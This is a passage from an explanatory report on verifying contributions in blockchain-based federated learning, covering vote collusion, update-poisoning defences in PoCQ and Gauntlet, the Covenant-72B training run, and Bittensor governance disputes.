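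Colluders can also profit. With the five voters from the 30% case and deposits of 10 tokens each, colluders who always vote against the honest members lose about 5 tokens per round on average, because they are usually outnumbered. If they recognise each other, they can vote honestly when outnumbered and attack only when they have the majority. They then gain about 5 tokens per round on average and never lose any.

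*ZK-HybridFL* relies on challenges instead. Its ledger lets each new block build on several recent ones, which nodes check first. In an "orphanage attack", colluders quickly build on their own invalid blocks, so these no longer count as recent and honest nodes never check them. Any node that finds such a block can challenge it by staking some of its tokens. A group of trusted "oracles" then checks the block's proof and revokes the block if more than two-thirds of them find it invalid.

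The incentives seem to favor submitting invalid blocks over challenging them. Checking a block takes effort, and a challenger only gets its tokens back if it is right and loses some of them if it is wrong. Whoever submitted the invalid block loses nothing, because the designers didn't want to punish honest mistakes. The system also depends on participants trusting the oracles, who are themselves verifying workers.

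### PoCQ: votes that other nodes can recompute

PoCQ uses several of these remedies together, but not deposits. Abed and colleagues want the evidence for each vote to be public, so that a dishonest vote can be disproved without relying on the majority's opinion. In the current version, a round works as follows:

1. Each trainer publishes a signed hash of its update and the size of the change in each of the model's four layers.
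2. Once the block with these commitments has closed, the trainer sends the update to four to six verifying workers, whom the previous block's hash has already determined.
3. Each verifying worker checks the update against the hash and the published sizes. It then runs PoCQ's tests of size and direction, comparing the update with the others it holds, including its own.
4. It publishes its vote along with the four size ratios and the cosine behind it.
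5. The other nodes check the votes and permanently remove anyone who has provably cheated. They discard the removed nodes' votes and count the rest, weighted by reputation.

Because every trainer commits before anyone reveals an update, attackers cannot fit their updates to the honest ones from the same round.

Suppose a verifying worker votes against an honest trainer. If the worker publishes the true ratios and cosine, its vote contradicts them. If it falsely claims that two layers are three times too large, any node can calculate the true ratios from the published sizes and the assignment list. In both cases, the network removes the worker.

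The cosine is harder to check because it depends on the full updates, which only the assigned verifying workers have. A dishonest worker can publish normal ratios and invent a cosine of −0.5. If this leads to a rejection, the trainer can challenge the vote, and the worker must reveal all the updates it used. The commitments prevent the worker from changing these updates. The worker is removed if the numbers don't match or if it fails to respond. A trainer whose challenge fails loses reputation.

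Challenges reduce privacy. A verifying worker that checks five trainers compares each update with five others, so answering one challenge reveals five updates to the network, most of them from participants who were not involved in the dispute. An attacker could send a bad update on purpose, challenge the rejection and collect the revealed updates, losing some reputation.

A bigger gap is that nobody can challenge an approval, because only a rejected trainer can challenge a vote. If a trainer flips the sign of its update, the sizes stay normal, and a malicious verifying worker can approve it with an invented cosine of +0.5. The honest verifying workers will publish strongly negative cosines for the same update, but no rule acts on the disagreement. With 8 malicious nodes among 20, five verifying workers per trainer and equal reputations, a malicious trainer has a malicious majority among its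 verifying workers about 24% of the time, so nearly two flipped updates per round could get through. Letting any of the update's verifying workers challenge the others would probably close most of this gap.

Lazy verifying workers benefit from the same rule. They can calculate the ratios from public data without downloading the update, make up a harmless-looking cosine and approve the update.

### Removal and suspension

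PoCQ removes a node permanently only for things that an honest node would not do:

- revealing an update that doesn't match its hash;
- publishing sizes that don't match the update;
- resubmitting its own old update;
- submitting an update that another node committed to first;
- publishing a vote that contradicts its evidence.

A rejected update only lowers the trainer's reputation, since unusual data can also cause a rejection. After five warm-up rounds, each rejection changes the reputation R to 0.9R − 0.1, and a node whose reputation falls below 0.1 is suspended for five rounds. A node starts at 0.5, so three rejections in a row lead to suspension (R falls to 0.35, 0.215 and then 0.094). The node returns with a reputation of 0.5, but each further suspension lasts twice as long as the one before.

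This is much better for honest hospitals than the earlier version, which excluded them permanently. However, a hospital whose updates always fail would still miss 35 of the first 49 rounds.

Permanent removal also depends on controlling who joins. In PoCQ, a node's identity is its public key, and anyone can create a new key. This is not a problem among hospitals that know each other, but on an open network a removed node could return with a new key and a reputation of 0.5.

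### PoCQ under attack

Abed and colleagues tested bad-mouthing by having 3, 6 or 9 of the 20 nodes vote against every update they checked. PoCQ removed all the dishonest nodes and none of the honest ones. With nine dishonest voters, accuracy was 75.80%, compared with 77.59% without an attack. Majority voting would have worked poorly here, because with nine dishonest nodes out of 20, a small committee would often have a dishonest majority.

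The voters in this test were crude, though, and the nodes caught them because their votes contradicted public evidence. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with voters who invent cosines. Catching those voters depends on challenges.

The stress test used between 4 and 11 malicious trainers. Gaussian noise did little harm even with 11, reducing accuracy only from 77.2% to 73.1%. The attackers' noise points in random directions, so they cannot pull the median towards a common target, and each noisy update is still large enough to stand out.

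Sign flipping was far more dangerous because all the attackers push the same way:

| Malicious nodes, of 20 | PoCQ's accuracy | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 96% |

With nine classes, an accuracy of 13.2% is close to random guessing. The accuracy of VBFL and LBFL collapsed at the same point, to 18.6% and 4.7%. Abed and colleagues put the limit at half the network. They tried two committee sizes, and the larger one didn't help.

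Counting the possible comparison groups shows why the collapse is so sudden. Suppose each verifying worker compares an update with its own and those of four other trainers. With eight attackers, when an honest verifying worker judges an honest trainer, most of the updates in its comparison group are flipped about 21% of the time. For a malicious verifying worker, whose own update is already flipped, the chance is about 51%. The average over all verifying workers is about 34%, so most of an honest trainer's verifying workers will usually approve its update. With ten attackers, the average is 56%, and most will usually reject it. Rejected nodes then drop out of later comparisons, which strengthens the effect.

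The subtler attacks also cause problems for the voting. In the LIE runs with uneven data, the attackers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. Such attackers pass the tests more easily than honest nodes, so they keep a high reputation and their votes count in full.

Among the tests with dishonest voters, PoCQ did worst when Abed and colleagues combined six bad-mouthing voters with four trainers using the Fang attack. PoCQ removed all six voters but none of the four poisoning trainers, and it suspended four honest nodes. This raised the poisoners' share from four of 20 nodes to four of ten, and accuracy fell to 67.72%.

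## What live networks put on the chain, and whether a chain is needed

Most of the designs in the earlier sections ran only in simulations or on small test networks. Bittensor, by contrast, is a live public blockchain on which strangers train AI models. It is divided into subnets, separate marketplaces that each set one task. On each subnet, trainers (called miners) do the task, verifying workers (validators) score them, and the chain pays both in tokens. On Subnet 3, the company Covenant AI had unvetted participants train language models together and checked their updates with a system called Gauntlet.

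### How Gauntlet scores an update

In each round, all trainers start from the same global model, train on public web text and upload an update during a short window at the end. A verifying worker then picks a few trainers at random. For each one, it measures the model's error, or loss, on a random batch of text, applies a small part of the trainer's update and measures the loss again. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the score as

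loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the loss, θ is the global model, D is the batch of text, Δ is the update and β is a step smaller than the normal training step. A positive score means that the update made the model better at predicting text.

Chen and colleagues abandoned a similar before-and-after test for VBFL because honest devices fitted the model to their own data and made it worse on everyone else's. Gauntlet's trainers all work on portions of the same public dataset, so an honest update should help on any other portion too. Gauntlet also avoids VBFL's problem of choosing a threshold, because the verifying worker only ranks the trainers. Their order is more stable than their scores, which vary widely from round to round. The worker feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which keeps a running rating for each trainer. In a simulation,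 a trainer that processed twice as much text as the others soon outranked them, and one that was three steps behind the global model dropped in the rankings.

Trainers can see each other's updates, so they could copy a good one. To catch this, Gauntlet gives each trainer its own portion of the text every round. The verifying worker calculates the loss score twice, once on the trainer's portion and once on random text. A trainer that really used its portion should usually do better on it. The verifying worker keeps a running record μ of the results:

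μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · s

Here s is +1 if the update did better on the trainer's own portion and −1 if it did worse, and γ sets how slowly the record μ changes. Over time, μ settles near the average of s. An honest trainer that does better on its own portion 80% of the time ends up with μ around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier is equally likely to get +1 or −1, so its μ stays around 0. The trainer's final score is μ times its rating, so a copier's score is close to 0 however good the copied update is.

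PoCQ caught none of the copiers who slightly altered a neighbour's update. Gauntlet's check should do better, because small random changes don't make an update fit the copier's own portion of text. But s records only which score was higher, not by how much, so a trainer might pass by mixing a little real training on its own portion into a copied update.

Checks that need less compute cover more trainers. A trainer fails them if it misses the upload window, sends the wrong format or has drifted more than about three steps from the verifying worker's copy of the model. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four in a row reduce it to about a third of its earlier value.

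A trainer's pay grows with the square of the gap between its final score and the lowest score. Suppose scores rise in proportion to computing power and the lowest is near zero. Someone who enters ten graphics cards as one trainer then earns about ten times as much (10² = 100) as someone who enters them as ten separate trainers (10 × 1² = 10). This discourages people from registering many false identities.

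The first live run averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring trainers with equal weight, but the verifying workers could compare only five trainers per round. Most updates therefore probably entered the model because of their trainers' past ratings. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could damage the model with one bad update before its rating falls. They limit this by scaling all updates to the same size before averaging, so that no single update can dominate. An attacker who builds up a good rating and then sends a harmful update of normal size would still get it into the model at least once.

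### Two open training runs

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. For comparison, they trained another model conventionally on 15 machines for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The comparison slightly favours the Gauntlet run, because its trainers could process more text than the default amount and seem to have done so. They processed an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 120 billion in the conventional run.

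In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join without approval, but each trainer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics cards, which rules out most people. On average, 24.4 trainers were active at a time and 16.9 contributed to each round, which was limited to 20 contributors. At least 70 different trainers contributed over the whole run.

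An uncompressed update to this model is 288 gigabytes. The trainers divided the parameters into groups of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each group, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. Each group then took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which made an update about 146 times smaller, or about 2 gigabytes. As in Cui and colleagues' system, the trainers made up for the omitted changes in later rounds.

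The paper reports that exchanging the updates took 70 seconds per round, after 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But with 20 contributors, each trainer has to download about 37 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The reported time fits a limit of 500 megabytes per second, which is far faster than an ordinary internet connection.

The results were similar to those of two models that other groups had trained in data centres:

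| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 76.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
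| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests, after training on just over half as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Clark calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026" in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*. The run shows that strangers can train a large model together, but not that they can keep up with the leading companies.

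The trainers worked on assigned portions of public web text, not on private data, so this also isn't federated learning in the usual sense. Gauntlet depends on this difference. A verifying worker can compare a trainer's own portion with random text only because it has both, and the ranking is fair only because everyone's data are alike. If the trainers were hospitals, the verifying worker could not see their data, and a hospital with unusual patients would get a low rating for honest work.

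### Which jobs the chain does

| Job | Where it happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Registering trainers | On the chain | Anyone who wants to join |
| Timing the upload window | On the chain, by its block times | The network |
| Sharing the access keys to updates | On the chain | Each trainer |
| Storing the updates | Cloudflare, a commercial cloud service | Each trainer, in its own account |
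| Testing the updates | On private machines | Verifying workers |
| Choosing which updates count | On a private machine | The verifying worker with the most stake |
| Combining the updates | On private machines | Every trainer, for itself |
| Recording scores and paying | On the chain | Verifying workers submit scores; the chain calculates the pay |

The chain is therefore mainly a membership list, a clock and a payment system. An access key shows where an update is stored but, unlike a hash, can't be used to check whether the file has changed. The group has to rely on the cloud provider's timestamps to show that a verifying worker tested the same file everybody else downloaded. The exchange also stops if Cloudflare goes down, and Lidin and colleagues list this dependence as a disadvantage.

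### Who decides on Bittensor

One verifying worker decides which updates enter the model. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and write that later versions could decentralise the decision. Trainers can ignore the worker's list of chosen updates, but if they combine different ones, their models drift from the others and they lose pay.

Several verifying workers decide the pay. Each submits scores, and a procedure called Yuma consensus takes the stake-weighted median and cuts any higher score down to it. Suppose three verifying workers hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake and want to give a trainer 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 of the rewards. The weighted median is 0.1, because the first worker holds more than half of the stake and can decide the result alone. Verifying workers earn more if they agree with the median, which tempts them to copy the scores of whichever has the most stake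 instead of testing anything.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured stake concentration between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets would have been enough for a majority. These figures include trainers, who often hold little stake. Among verifying workers alone, the top 1% held 66%. Lui and Sun work for FLock, a competitor. Bittensor changed its staking system just after their data end, so the current numbers may be different.

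Even fewer parties control the rules. Bittensor's *Governance* page explains that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which develops the network, control changes to the chain's software and other privileged operations. There is no voting on the chain. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a replacement that was not yet in use as of August 2026. Two of three key holders would have to approve a change, and a group of up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners could then cancel it if 51% voted against it. Otherwise it would take effect within two days. Bittensor's developer documentation also describes a planned move away from proof of authority, in which a fixed set of approved nodes produces the blocks.

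This became a public dispute about a month after the Covenant-72B paper. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the Gauntlet paper, of controlling the three keys in practice, suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. The next day, Steeves denied being able to suspend payments and described the sales as small. He did not respond to the claim about the keys, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

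The public ledger showed that Steeves had sold tokens, as Steeves acknowledged, but it could not show whether the sales were a punishment. They could also have reduced Covenant's income without Steeves having any special power. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* explains that since November 2025, a subnet's share of new tokens has depended on how much TAO people move into and out of it. A large holder can therefore lower a subnet's payments just by selling.

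Covenant then sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once. Gaspar, who has a declared financial interest in the network, thinks many of Dare's allegations have been dispelled. Either way, the sale shows a risk for trainers, because the chain pays them automatically but in a token whose price can collapse if the subnet's owner leaves. Steeves responded by proposing to tie ownership of a subnet to how long its owner commits to holding its tokens. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a version in which others could take over a subnet more than a year old once they reached a 10% threshold.

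Subnet 3 then ran a different kind of contest, whose technical report lists Steeves as first author. Each participant trained a complete model, starting from the current best one, and the new model took its place if it predicted text better by a clear margin. The hash of the block containing the submission determined the test passages, so participants could not know them in advance. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that 203 of 2,163 challengers won between June and August 2026. The best model has only 8.6 billion parameters but averaged 62.3% on eleven tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

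In this contest, nobody combines updates, so nobody has to check them. The test only has to compare finished models, which is much easier than judging 20 partial contributions. But each participant needs enough hardware to train the whole model, and the group cannot pool private data this way.

### IOTA and FLock

IOTA, on Bittensor's Subnet 9, splits the model instead of the data. Each trainer holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that an earlier contest on the subnet, in which whole models competed, encouraged participants to hoard models and required each participant to fit an entire model on its own hardware.

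In IOTA, an orchestrator assigns the layers, tracks everyone's progress and decides when to merge. A verifying worker secretly picks a trainer, repeats part of its work and checks that the results are close. This tests whether the trainer did the prescribed calculation, whereas Gauntlet tests whether an update helps. IOTA's trainers therefore cannot earn more by finding a better training method, while Gauntlet encourages its trainers to look for one.

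The merging step has its own check. Trainers with the same layers cut their parameters into as many pieces as there are pairs of trainers, and each pair averages one piece. With 50 trainers, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pieces, and every trainer shares one with each of the other 49. A trainer that cheats will disagree with nearly all its partners, while an honest one disagrees only with cheats. If 10 of the 50 fail, only the 45 pieces shared by two failing trainers are lost, less than 4% of the total.

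IOTA thus has a strong internal audit, but the orchestrator is a central server. The updates and intermediate results also go through shared storage, and the blockchain is again used mainly to pay people.

FLock takes an approach closer to ordinary federated learning. Sun, who co-wrote the Bittensor study, also co-wrote the deposit scheme by Dong and colleagues, in which participants vote after running tests on their own private data. Gauntlet's verifying workers need no private data, so it avoids that scheme's penalties for honest voters in the minority.

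### Systems with private data

The next-word suggestions in Google's Gboard phone keyboard, the best-known use of federated learning on private data, rely on a central server. The blockchain systems for hospitals described in the earlier sections are research prototypes.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, go further, writing that no blockchain-based federated learning framework is ready for production. That claim may be out of date because it rests on a 2022 review. A blockchain has since coordinated a large training run, Covenant-72B, though that run did not use private data.

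### Whether a group needs a chain

Witt and colleagues argue for a chain because a central server can exclude participants, refuse to pay them, or fail and stop the training. A chain gives everyone the same record, lets members take part as equals and pays them by fixed rules. Simpler methods can provide most of these advantages.

A signed log would give a group of hospitals most of the shared record:

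1. Each hospital signs the hash of its update and sends both to the server, which returns a signed receipt.
2. The server publishes a signed list of the hashes it has used, along with the hash of the previous list.
3. The hospitals compare their lists.

If the server leaves out C's update, as in the first example, C can show its receipt. If the server gives different lists to different hospitals, its signatures prove it. The server can also prove that it screened and combined the updates correctly, as in the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, and the hospitals can check that proof themselves.

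The log cannot force the server to keep working, but every hospital has the latest global model, so another member can take over after a delay. A chain would handle the takeover automatically, but a small group gains little from it, since a three-member group running PBFT cannot tolerate even one malicious member.

A chain is no better for judging quality than an auditor the participants agree on. In Proof-of-Verifying and *DICE*, participants already rely on the test data of whoever ordered the model. Unlike a small committee, a central server can also take a simple median of all the updates, though this reduces privacy somewhat.

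The case for a chain is stronger for payment, especially among strangers in different countries who have no contract with each other. But somebody still writes the payment rules, and the owner of a Bittensor subnet can in effect refuse to pay trainers, as a server's operator can. Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for trainers, partly because this can raise a subnet's own income.

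Witt and colleagues propose a payment rule that a smart contract could apply with little computation. Two participants use their models to label images from a public test set. The contract pays them based on how often their labels for the same image match, minus how often their labels for different images match. If two honest participants' labels match 90% of the time on the same image and 10% of the time on different images, the payment is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per image. If both lazily answer "healthy" every time, their labels always match in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

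This method needs no correct answers or majority vote. However, Witt and colleagues write that existing versions need information about how the data are distributed and more computation than is practical on a chain. Participants with unusual data would probably also earn less, because they would agree with the others less often.

A group can avoid a central server without using a chain. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023), whose current version covers work up to early 2026, divides designs into those that use a blockchain and those in which participants exchange updates directly with their neighbours and keep no common ledger. The second kind also removes the single point of failure, but each participant has to look after its own security, and participants may end up with different models. Different models are fine if each hospital mainly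 wants a good model for its own patients, but not if all the hospitals need to submit the same model to a regulator.

A chain therefore seems worth the trouble mainly for rivals who cannot agree on anyone to run a server, and for strangers who need automatic payment. Two competing banks might be such rivals, but two members are too few for Byzantine-fault-tolerant voting, so they would need other independent members. For hospitals that already have contracts with each other, a server with a signed log is probably enough. If they later stop trusting whoever runs the server, they can move to a permissioned chain, which would record the same signed hashes and lists.
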